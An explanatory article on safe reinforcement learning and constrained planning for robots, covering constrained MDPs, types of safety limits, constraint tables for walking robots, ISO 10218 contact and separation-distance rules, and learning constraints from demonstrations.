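# Safe reinforcement learning and constrained planning for physical robots

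## What does it mean for a robot to have a safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds separate numbers that measure harm and sets a limit on each. Engineers use these methods, often alongside planners that compute a path from a model of the robot, to get humanoids to walk and drones to avoid obstacles without damaging themselves or hurting anyone. What such a robot avoids depends on how its designers define each limit, and limits that sound alike in English can permit very different behaviour.

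The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds and the distance to the nearest obstacle. An *action* is a command that the robot carries out. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. The *reward* is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase its total. For a walking robot, the reward might increase with forward speed and decrease with wasted energy. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policies set target positions for the joints 50 times a second, and a simpler controller drives the motors towards those targets.

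The same action in the same state can have different results, because a foot may slip or a gust may catch a drone. A fixed sequence of commands can't adjust when this happens. For this reason, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the aim is to find the best mapping from states to actions, not just the best sequence of actions. The standard model in the field is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

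Learning by trial and error involves many failures, so roboticists mostly train policies in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage. The simulator's friction, weight, delays and sensor errors differ slightly from the real ones. Roboticists call the resulting difference between behaviour in simulation and on hardware the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training, so that the policy doesn't depend on any one version of the physics. Mestres and colleagues disturbed the simulated G1 and varied its contact friction and the errors in its joint sensors. For the Crazyflie, a small drone, they varied thrust, drag and command delays. The policies then ran on the real machines without further training.

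One can also bound the gap between the simulator and the real robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) assumes that the robot's next state never differs from the simulator's prediction by more than a known amount, which may vary with the state and the action. A policy that satisfies its constraint under all dynamics within this bound also satisfies it on the robot. But someone has to supply that bound, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too small.

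### The constrained Markov decision process

The simplest way to make a robot careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it hits something. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart: one number for the task, and another, the cost, for harm. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to work that Eitan Altman published in 1999. The problem is to find the policy that solves

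$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big)\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, and the maximum runs over all policies open to the robot.
- $t$ counts time steps; $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$.
- $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for that step.
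- $c_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of the $i$-th kind for that step, for example 1 if the arm touches a person and 0 otherwise. There are $m$ kinds of cost.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expectation: the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, given chance in the starting state, in the physics and in the policy's own choices.
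- $d_i$ is the limit on the $i$-th cost. Many papers call it the budget.

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. Nothing in the formula ensures that a feasible policy exists.

Both the expectation and the discount factor make the limit weaker than it looks. The expectation averages over runs, so safer runs can offset more dangerous ones. Discounting gives later events less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 50 decisions a second, a collision ten seconds into a run counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start, even if it injures someone just as badly.

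### Four kinds of constraint

Suppose two robot arms work beside people. The first touches someone in 10 runs out of 100, always with a force of 10 newtons. The second touches someone in 1 run out of 100, with a force of 100 newtons.

The standard constraint in a CMDP limits the *expected total cost*. Under this constraint, these arms are equally safe, since each averages 1 newton per run. But it does little to limit the cost of any single run. If costs are never negative, an average of at most $d$ means that no more than one run in ten costs $10d$ or more, but the constraint still allows those runs.

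A constraint on the *probability of violation* requires

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{the robot enters an unsafe state at any time in the run})\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. By this measure the second arm is ten times safer than the first. Each run, before it starts, has at most a $\delta$ chance of going wrong, but the constraint leaves open how wrong. It also matters which stretch of time the probability covers. Bloor and colleagues write the requirement separately for each time step, as control engineers often do. A 1 per cent chance at each step sounds strict; yet over 500 steps, if the steps were independent, more than 99 runs in 100 would contain a violation.

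The probability of harm and its expected cost are the same when the harm can happen only once per run, as with a fall that ends the run, but otherwise they differ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A designer who wants at most 5 per cent of runs to fail can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05. This limit meets the target but can be much stricter than necessary. If each failed run contains 50 unsafe steps, it allows only one failure in a thousand runs.

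Mestres and colleagues took this indirect route after finding that training on the probability itself tended to stall, possibly because the training signal is sparse, recording only whether the whole run was safe. They also worked out how discounting affects the translation. For a ten-second run at 50 decisions a second with $\gamma=0.99$, their formula guarantees only that the violation probability is at most about $30\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$ that bound is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A tighter limit on cost restores the guarantee but makes the robot more cautious.

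*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) looks at the bad cases alone. It comes from finance, where, as *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, it is the expected return in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. Applied to a robot's cost, the constraint reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{total cost of a run})\le d,$$

and the left side is the average cost over the most costly share $\alpha$ of runs. In the worst 1 per cent of runs the first arm averages 10 newtons and the second averages 100, so a CVaR limit of 20 newtons admits the first arm and rules out the second, the reverse of the ranking by probability. With $\alpha=1$ the measure is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. What it promises about a single run is that, if the run turns out to be among the worst, its cost will be tolerable on average. An individual run in that group can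 still exceed the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that CVaR constraints often do not fit the linear structure of a CMDP, so they call for specialised algorithms.

The strictest kind is a constraint on *every step*:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le d\quad\text{at every }t\text{, with probability 1.}$$

Here $d$ limits the cost of each step instead of the total. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a drone's altitude corridor and a motor's torque limit, which must hold at every step because exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. Of the four types of constraint, only this one guarantees anything definite about an individual run, and the guarantee depends on its assumptions. It is also the hardest to train for, so robot builders often leave it to a separate layer that corrects commands at run time. However, "at every step" can also describe a limit on the *expected* cost at each step,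 which individual runs can still exceed. This is one of the seven common formulations that Wachi and colleagues list.

### A fast arm, a slow arm and a penalty

Suppose a robot arm can do its task fast, with a reward of 10 and a 0.20 probability of contact with a person, or slowly, with a reward of 6 and a 0.02 probability of contact. It chooses a speed once per run, and the limit on expected contacts is 0.10 per run.

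With a penalty of $w$ points of reward per contact, moving fast earns $10-0.20w$ on average and moving slowly earns $6-0.02w$. The two are equal when $0.18w=4$, or $w\approx22.2$. At lower weights, the arm always moves fast and makes contact twice as often as the limit permits. At higher weights, it always moves slowly and makes contact at only a fifth of the permitted rate.

The optimal policy for the CMDP does better by choosing at random whether to move fast in each run. If the arm moves fast with probability $p$, the expected number of contacts is $0.20p+0.02(1-p)$, which reaches the limit of 0.10 at $p=4/9$. The expected reward is then $10\times4/9+6\times5/9\approx7.78$.

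No fixed penalty singles out this policy. Even at the weight where fast and slow tie, $w\approx22.2$, both score 5.56, and so does every mixture of the two. The right mixture maximises the penalised reward, but so does moving fast every time, so training on that reward doesn't favour one over the other. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that a fixed penalty is enough the "scalarization fallacy". They argue more generally that a fixed penalty turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, while some CMDPs have only randomised ones. Training on the weighted reward will then often return a deterministic policy, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes, and that policy can fall short of the CMDP's optimum.

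The arm is not an unusual case. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. The robot can solve the problem by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available in each place, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that it will learn to do so. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that the best policy under a constraint can also change with how often the robot starts in each state, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting point. His example is a machine with a left and a right state that can either stay on the left or move right. If 75% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays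 there with probability 2/3, but if 60% do, that probability drops to 1/3.

In some cases, this problem matters less to someone who builds robots than the algebra suggests. The arm has only two speeds. If it had a continuous range, and each further gain in reward added more risk than the last, the optimum would be a single intermediate speed, which some fixed penalty would select. For hard constraints on the state, *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a large enough fixed penalty suffices in theory, because the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP on the safe set, the states from which the robot can still avoid violations forever. But it also warns that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration.

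The right weight is still hard to find, because it depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions, which nobody knows before training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Joshua Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with several fixed penalties. A weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to collect any reward. Mestres and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, in both safety and performance, on a simulated humanoid that learned to squat. But they could not say how to choose that penalty in advance, and on the drone task larger penalties made training unstable. I think this difficulty is a stronger practical argument for constraints than the coin tosses are. A safety engineer can understand a limit of one contact in ten runs,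 but can't tell what a weight of 22.2 will do until someone has trained the robot and counted the contacts. Constrained training adjusts the weight automatically, raising it while the cost is over the limit.

The arm example also shows that a constraint on average risk permits individual runs that exceed the limit. In 900 runs, the optimal policy moves fast 400 times, with about 80 contacts, and slowly 500 times, with about 10. The average chance of contact is exactly at the limit of 0.10, but anyone who stands beside the arm during a fast run faces a 0.20 chance. Bloor and colleagues remark that constraints in expectation are typically insufficient for most engineering systems, and this example illustrates why. Szepesvári raises a different concern, that randomized policies like this one are hard to account for and explain in fields such as autonomous driving. If the designers require the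 chance of contact to be at most 0.10 in every run, the arm must always move slowly, and the expected reward falls from 7.78 to 6.

Limiting the probability of contact to 0.10, averaged over all runs, gives the same 4 in 9, because a run here has at most one contact. A CVaR constraint could instead require that the worst tenth of runs average no more than half a contact each. The overall probability of contact must then be at most 0.05, so the arm may move fast in 1 run of 6, for an expected reward of 6.67. A ban on contact at every step has no solution, since even the slow movement has a 0.02 risk of contact. The designers would have to give the arm a third option, such as stopping when a person comes near.

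### Safety during training and safety in use

All of this describes a finished policy, but a robot that learns on hardware must also be safe while it learns. The arm can only discover that fast movement causes contact in one run of five by moving fast many times and hitting people. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* calls safety in the finished policy "safe execution" and safety during training "safe learning". Many CMDP algorithms provide only the first. As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, these algorithms ensure safety once training has converged but may violate the constraints before then.

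Safety during training requires that $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy that the robot uses in its $n$-th practice run and $J_c$ is the expected total cost. As Wendl and colleagues point out, poor performance is tolerable while the robot learns, but poor safety is not. Because $J_c$ is an average, the total cost of a single practice run can still exceed $d$ even when every policy meets the requirement.

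To meet a safety constraint during training, a robot needs knowledge that it cannot gain by trial and error. Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be considered safe without assumptions about the dynamics. They assume from the start that at least one policy keeps its cost below the limit, with a margin, under every model of the robot that is still plausible. Training in a simulator does not require this knowledge, because violations there harm nobody.

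Safety in use then depends on the sim-to-real gap. Suppose the arm learned its 4-in-9 policy in a simulator where the risk of fast movement was 0.20, but the true risk on the factory floor is 0.25. The expected number of contacts per run rises to 0.122, above the limit of 0.10, even though the same policy met that limit exactly in training.

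## Where do hand-written costs and limits come from?

A CMDP takes its costs and limits as given, so someone has to supply them. Algorithms can infer costs from people's behaviour, but an engineer who knows the hazard can often write the cost directly. For example, a motor rated for 20 newton-metres (N·m) of torque, or turning force, may be damaged above that. Suppose the policy's commands produce torques of 18, 19, 21, 25 and 17 N·m over five steps.

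The simplest cost is an *indicator*, which is 1 at each step where the torque exceeds the rating and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.4 here, because two of the five steps exceed the rating. The engineer could instead measure the *size of the excess*, which is 1 N·m at the third step, 5 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 1.2. Or the cost could be the torque itself, with a limit on its *running average*. That average is 20, so this run would satisfy a limit of 20 even though the motor exceeded its rating twice.

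These costs also give the learner different signals. If training lowers the peak from 25 to 22 N·m, the excess drops from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average torque from 20 to 19.4, but the indicator stays at 0.4. An indicator can still guide training because a policy acts partly at random while it learns, so a small shift towards gentler commands brings some borderline steps under the rating. It gives almost no guidance if the policy's torques are all far above the rating.

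In return, the indicator has a clear meaning, because its average is the probability of a violation at a given step. The average excess combines how often violations occur with how large they are, so it cannot separate the two, just as average force could not distinguish the two robot arms. A running average gives a signal at every step, including safe ones, and suits harm that builds up, such as heat in a motor, better than harm from a single peak.

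### Eleven constraints for a walking robot

The practice of writing a legged robot's hardware limits and its style of walking as one long list of constraints dates from 2023, when Kim, Oh and colleagues proposed it in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* to avoid tuning rewards. Earlier walking controllers had used 6 to 14 weighted reward terms, and finding weights that worked together often took several months. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier constrained controller by Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) still needed a generator of reference movements and hand-set weights on several costs.

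Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and changing commands smoothly, and made everything else a constraint. Six constraints are "probabilistic", meaning their costs are indicators. The other five limit the average of some quantity. The table gives each cost, its limit and the value the trained policy reached in a simulation of Raibo, a four-legged robot.

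| Constraint | Cost at each step | Limit | Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle (probabilistic) | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Joint speed (probabilistic) | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Joint torque (probabilistic) | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Body contact (probabilistic) | 1 for a self-collision or if any part but a foot touches the terrain | 0.025 | 0.002 |
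| Body height and tilt (probabilistic) | 1 if outside the permitted range | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Gait pattern (probabilistic) | Share of feet on or off the ground at the wrong time | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Unwanted body motion (average) | Mean of vertical speed, roll rate and pitch rate | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Foot slip (average) | Mean sliding speed of the points in contact | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Foot clearance (average) | Minus the height of the foot at mid-swing | −0.07 m | −0.11 m |
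| Foot height (average) | Height of the highest foot | 0.11 m | 0.09 m |
| Symmetry (average) | Difference between an action and the mirrored action in the mirrored state | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The foot clearance cost has a minus sign because a CMDP sets only upper limits, so "at least 7 cm" becomes "at most −7 cm". The foot slip cost is an average because a foot on slippery ground always slides a little, and an indicator would count every such step as a violation.

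Many of these numbers come from the robot's description file, which lists its links, joints and motor ratings. Kim and colleagues took the permitted ranges of joint speed and torque from this file, but used judgement to set other ranges. They gave all the four-legged robots equivalent joint-angle ranges, and chose the hip ranges for Atlas, a two-legged humanoid, after watching online videos of it walking.

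One study trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. Every controller met all eleven limits. Some limits changed with the robot's size and shape, but only one of the three reward weights, the one on torque, needed tuning from robot to robot. It ranged from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for the small Mini-cheetah.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues tuned a controller with twelve reward terms and no constraints until it walked well on Raibo, then trained it with the same settings on Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy. On Anymal C, it followed commands poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position, while the constrained version transferred well. On Raibo, however, the reward-only controller followed velocity commands more closely, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the constrained version. Kim and colleagues attribute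 this to a different formula for the velocity reward. When they used that formula with the constraints, the error fell to 0.37.

They also recorded how an engineer might fix a simulated robot that scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and ignored the desired gait. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training. The weight on body contact went from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and a weight on foot slip high enough to stop the sliding also spoiled the robot's speed. With constraints, it took three rounds, one for each problem. The ratio of nine to three means little, because this is a single example in which the inventors of the method played the engineer and changed the weights by factors of 10 or 100. But the limit on foot slip is a speed, 0.1 m/s, which an engineer can choose before any training.

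Only Raibo and Mini-cheetah walked on real ground. Over about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all far below 0.025. The robot's sensors could not directly measure the other costs, so the hardware test checked only three of the eleven constraints. The policy on the robot had also never trained under the constraints. Kim and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy using information available only in simulation, such as ground friction, and then a "student" policy to copy it from sensor readings alone. The student's training penalised differences from the teacher but had no separate term for the costs.

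The limits are also looser than they look. Each robot has twelve motorised joints, and the joint costs measure the share of joints outside their range. A limit of 0.025 therefore allows an average of 0.3 joints out of range, so one knee could spend 30 per cent of its time beyond its permitted angle if the other eleven joints always stayed within theirs. An engineer who wants a tighter limit on that knee needs a separate constraint for it.

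### Limits that protect people

Description files give limits for motors but not for human bodies. For industrial robots, limits that protect people come mainly from ISO 10218, a safety standard that the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as sold. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished installation and includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, the same arm may be harmless when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a knife. In the European Union, the standard is one voluntary way to meet the legal requirements for machinery, according to the edition from the regional standards body, CEN (2025).

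The standard offers two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it gentle. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot before anyone can touch it.

The 2025 revision of the industrial robot safety standard has an annex that lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the revision kept the values of 2016. Each region has separate limits for *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, and *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil. The table is formally guidance, but the main text refers to it, and the installer must now measure contact forces and pressures.

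The limits are based partly on pain experiments. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers, describes how researchers first derived provisional limits from published injury data, then worked with the University of Mainz to map pain thresholds by pressing a plunger against the body. The plunger had a flat metal face of 1.4 cm², according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025). That paper also describes a new category of weak robot, Class I, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kg and which can't move faster than 250 mm/s or press harder than 50 N. In the Mainz data, 50 N is below the pain threshold at every point tested on the body. The standard assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm² for such a robot, so the pressure is at most 100 N/cm², which is also below the pain threshold.

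Force and pressure need separate limits because the shape of the tool matters. Borrow the Class I figures as an example. A push of 40 N through a 4 cm² pad gives 10 N/cm² and passes both limits. The same push through an edge of 0.2 cm² gives 200 N/cm², twice the pressure limit. For a body region $b$ with force limit $F_b$ and pressure limit $p_b$, an engineer could write the cost as

$$c_t=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{F_t}{F_b}-1,\ \frac{p_t}{p_b}-1\Big),$$

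where $F_t$ and $p_t$ are the force and pressure at step $t$. The pad then costs 0 and the edge costs 1.

To compute this cost in training, the simulator has to track which part of the body the robot touched, whether that part could recoil, and how the load spread over the skin. Hartmann and colleagues expect simulation to help installers find the worst points of contact at first, and to replace physical measurement only in the long term. Until then, a cost computed from simulated contact is an estimate, and someone still has to measure the actual value on the real installation.

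### How far away must the robot stay?

Separation is easier to put into a cost, because it needs only distances, speeds and times. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the protective separation distance, and the 2025 revision made it binding:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can walk towards the robot while it reacts and brakes.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
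- $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ is the error in the measured position of the person.
- $Z_r$ is the error in the position of the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts it at typically 0.1 mm, small enough to ignore.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, provide realistic numbers from work with a UR10e, an industrial arm. They assume that the person walks at 1.6 m/s, that the robot reacts in 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and that a margin of 0.25 m covers $C$ and the errors. Suppose the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. It needs $1.0/2.5=0.4$ s to brake, so the person can walk for 0.55 s in all:

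$$S_h=1.6\times0.55=0.88,\quad S_r=1.0\times0.15=0.15,\quad S_s=\frac{1.0^2}{2\times2.5}=0.20,$$

$$S_p=0.88+0.15+0.20+0.25=1.48\ \text{m}.$$

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 0.94 m, and once the person is within 0.49 m it must stand still.

Each assumption affects the required distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a related standard sets a speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Using the higher speed would increase the distance from 1.48 to 1.70 m. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses that the reaction time must include the slowest run of the software that detects people. Every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving.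 The formula also needs a known stopping time, which a robot that has to keep its balance may not have.

Cautious speed rules slow the work. When Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place with people nearby, an arm that followed the classical speed rule averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps.

As a cost, the rule compares the measured distance $x_t$ with the distance that the robot's current speed $v_t$ requires. The indicator and the excess are

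$$c_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_t<S_p(v_t)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_t=\max\big(0,\ S_p(v_t)-x_t\big).$$

With the person 1.2 m away and the arm approaching at 1.0 m/s, the indicator is 1 and the excess is 0.28 m. If the arm slows to 0.8 m/s, the required distance falls to 1.25 m and the excess to 0.05 m, but the indicator is still 1. At 0.5 m/s both are 0. Penalizing the excess therefore rewards even a small reduction in speed, whereas penalizing the indicator rewards only a reduction large enough to meet the required distance.

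The standard doesn't allow the robot to come too close, even for a small share of the time. In a CMDP, this corresponds to a limit of $d=0$. Because these costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that a breach has probability zero. With the limit of 0.025 that Kim and colleagues chose for their walking robots, an arm could spend 90 seconds of every hour too close to someone. Parma and colleagues use a controller that checks the rule 500 times a second while the arm moves, rather than leaving the rule to training.

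### Choosing the limit

An indicator cost requires two numbers: a threshold, and a limit on how often the robot may exceed it. The robot's documentation supplies only the threshold, such as the maximum torque for a joint listed in the description file. Kim and colleagues found a limit of zero hard to satisfy when the policy and the terrain are both random, so they used "a fairly small value" instead. For foot slip and unwanted body motion, they chose small limits based on the costs logged during training.

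If limits are set from logs, some policy can probably meet them, which the CMDP does not guarantee. But such limits reflect what the robot can achieve, which may be worse than what anyone should accept. This hardly matters for the style of a robot's walk. If a foot slides at 0.15 m/s when 0.10 m/s was possible, the robot loses some grip and energy.

Limits per step also add up quickly. At 100 steps a second, a limit of 0.025 on body contact allows an average of 2.5 steps with contact every second. The algorithm uses a discounted total, so Kim and colleagues convert a limit of $D$ per step into $d=D/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, 0.025 becomes 2.5, which is even harder to relate to what happens on the robot.

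One could instead start from an acceptable frequency of harm. Suppose an employer decides that a robot may hurt someone at most once in 20,000 hours of operation, roughly ten years of single shifts. At 100 steps a second that is 7.2 billion steps, so if each injury takes up one step, $D$ is about $1.4\times10^{-10}$. Kim and colleagues trained each policy for 1.6 billion steps. A policy that exactly met this limit would cause an average of 0.22 injuries in all that training, and most likely none, so a cost for injury itself is close to useless as a training signal at the rates people would accept. Engineers instead limit a more frequent event that precedes injury, such as a breach of the separation distance. The choice of $d$ then depends on what fraction of breaches lead to an injury, which is also missing from data sheets.

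Ferraro and colleagues report that, for most industrial robots, Part 1 of the revised standard accepts a safety function, such as an emergency brake, if its probability of dangerous failure is below $4.43\times10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one failure in 260 years of continuous operation. This limit applies to how reliably the brake works when the robot needs it. It does not cover how often people walk into the robot's path, how badly a collision would hurt them, or whether the robot brakes at the right distance.

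An acceptable frequency of harm depends on who is near the robot, what it carries, how bad the injury would be and who has agreed to the risk, none of which is a property of the hardware. ISO gives the example of an arm that might handle either a small hot metal bolt or a large box of paper tissues. The risk differs between the two loads even though the arm's description file is the same. The standard therefore requires a risk assessment for each application instead of setting one permitted rate of injury. It also assumes that everyone within reach is a working adult, in a place closed to the public. If the same arm moves to a hospital ward or a kitchen, its torque limits stay the same, but someone has to decide again how close it may come to a patient or a child, and how often it may exceed that limit.

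## Can costs be learned from people or written by language models?

An engineer who writes a cost has to know the hazard and be able to measure it. Often people know only that something looked wrong. A passenger can tell that a lane change was too tight, but few could write down the smallest safe gap as a function of the speeds of four cars. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, cite driving and robot navigation as tasks where risk and discomfort are hard to quantify and partly a matter of taste. Researchers have tried to infer the cost from what people do, which behaviour they prefer, and how they describe the danger.

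### What a demonstrator avoids

Inverse constraint learning starts from recordings of someone who does the task safely. It then works backwards:

1. Assume that the demonstrator maximises a reward that the learner already knows, such as arriving quickly.
2. Work out what a policy would do if it pursued that reward and nothing else.
3. Find the states that this policy would enter and the demonstrator did not, although entering them would have paid.
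4. Forbid the states that best explain the difference, and repeat until the best remaining behaviour resembles the recordings.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) credits Scobee and Sastry (2020) with a method that searches for the constraints under which the demonstrations are most likely. Malik and colleagues (2021), among others, approximated that search for continuous states and actions, which robots need because joint angles and speeds are continuous.

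"Most likely" requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The usual one, for a world without chance, is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if the run }\tau\text{ avoids }C,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $C$ is the set of forbidden states, $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of run $\tau$, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all runs that avoid $C$. Forbidding a run that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller, so the recorded runs become more probable. The effect is largest when the forbidden run has a high reward, which is why the search targets high-reward behaviour that the demonstrator did not choose.

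However, many constraints explain the same recordings. For example, a robot on a floor of twelve cells moves one cell at a time and loses a point for each move. The demonstrator drives it from A1 to D1 through the numbered cells.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | | | | |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Row 1** | start | | | goal (5) |

The direct route takes three moves, but the demonstrator used five, so something in row 1 seems to be off limits. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the demonstrator always takes a shortest permitted route and breaks ties at random.

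| Forbidden cells | Shortest permitted routes | Probability of the recorded route | Probability of recording it three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (direct) | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| C1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| B1 and C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B1, C1 and all of row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More recordings of this trip make it less plausible that only one cell is forbidden, but they can't show whether row 3 is dangerous, because no sensible route goes there. Under the formula above, forbidding row 3 even raises the likelihood a little, because the model gives wasteful detours a small probability. A search that only maximized likelihood would forbid every cell that no demonstrator entered. Baert and colleagues explain that many methods therefore use the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. This is a sensible way to avoid needless caution, but it isn't evidence about row 3.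 If the robot's next goal is D3, forbidding row 3 makes the job impossible, while the smallest set of constraints lets the robot drive along a row that nobody has shown to be safe.

The known reward matters just as much, because a demonstrator who likes to pass the window at B2 would take the detour even without a constraint. A few recordings are also not enough to reveal a limit. A demonstrator who drives straight through row 1 in one run out of ten would still produce three detours in a row 73 per cent of the time.

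### Rules that an engineer can read

Baert and colleagues derive costs from recordings of safe behaviour. Their method describes each recorded step by a few features, such as speed and distance to obstacles. It uses the way each feature's values cluster to pick the feature that best separates the data, divides that feature's values into intervals, and repeats the process within each interval. This produces a decision tree whose branches describe boxes in feature space. Steps inside a box have a cost of 0, and steps outside every box have a cost of 1.

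In the smallest example, a robot travels from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around a forbidden block. From three demonstrations, the tree learns two boxes that form an L along the bottom and up the right-hand side, giving a constraint with six conditions. The method then trains a policy under all six and discards those that the policy seldom attempts to break, on the grounds that a rule matters only if breaking it would increase the reward. The one remaining condition is that $x$ must not lie between 0.1 and 0.7 while $y$ is above 0.3. An engineer can check this against a floor plan, which is hard to do with a constraint represented by a neural network.

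The method builds the tree without a reward but uses the reward to prune the rules. Pruning also removes protection that a different task might need. Baert and colleagues' theoretical argument for the approach fails because they wrongly claim that a union of boxes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe points stays safe. In their own L-shape, the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both safe, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is forbidden.

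In experiments by Baert and colleagues, the learned constraints depended partly on the task demonstrated. Two simulated robots, Point and Car, were trained to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true cost, not from people. When the Point robot learned to reach goals under constraints from goal-reaching demonstrations, its reward was 13.9 and its true cost 27.9. Under constraints from box-pushing demonstrations, the cost fell to 4.5, but the reward fell to 0.5. For box-pushing, switching to constraints from goal-reaching demonstrations raised the cost from 26.2 to 54.5 without increasing the reward. Both tasks required the robot to avoid hazards, but the constraints also reflected how a robot normally moves in the demonstrated task.

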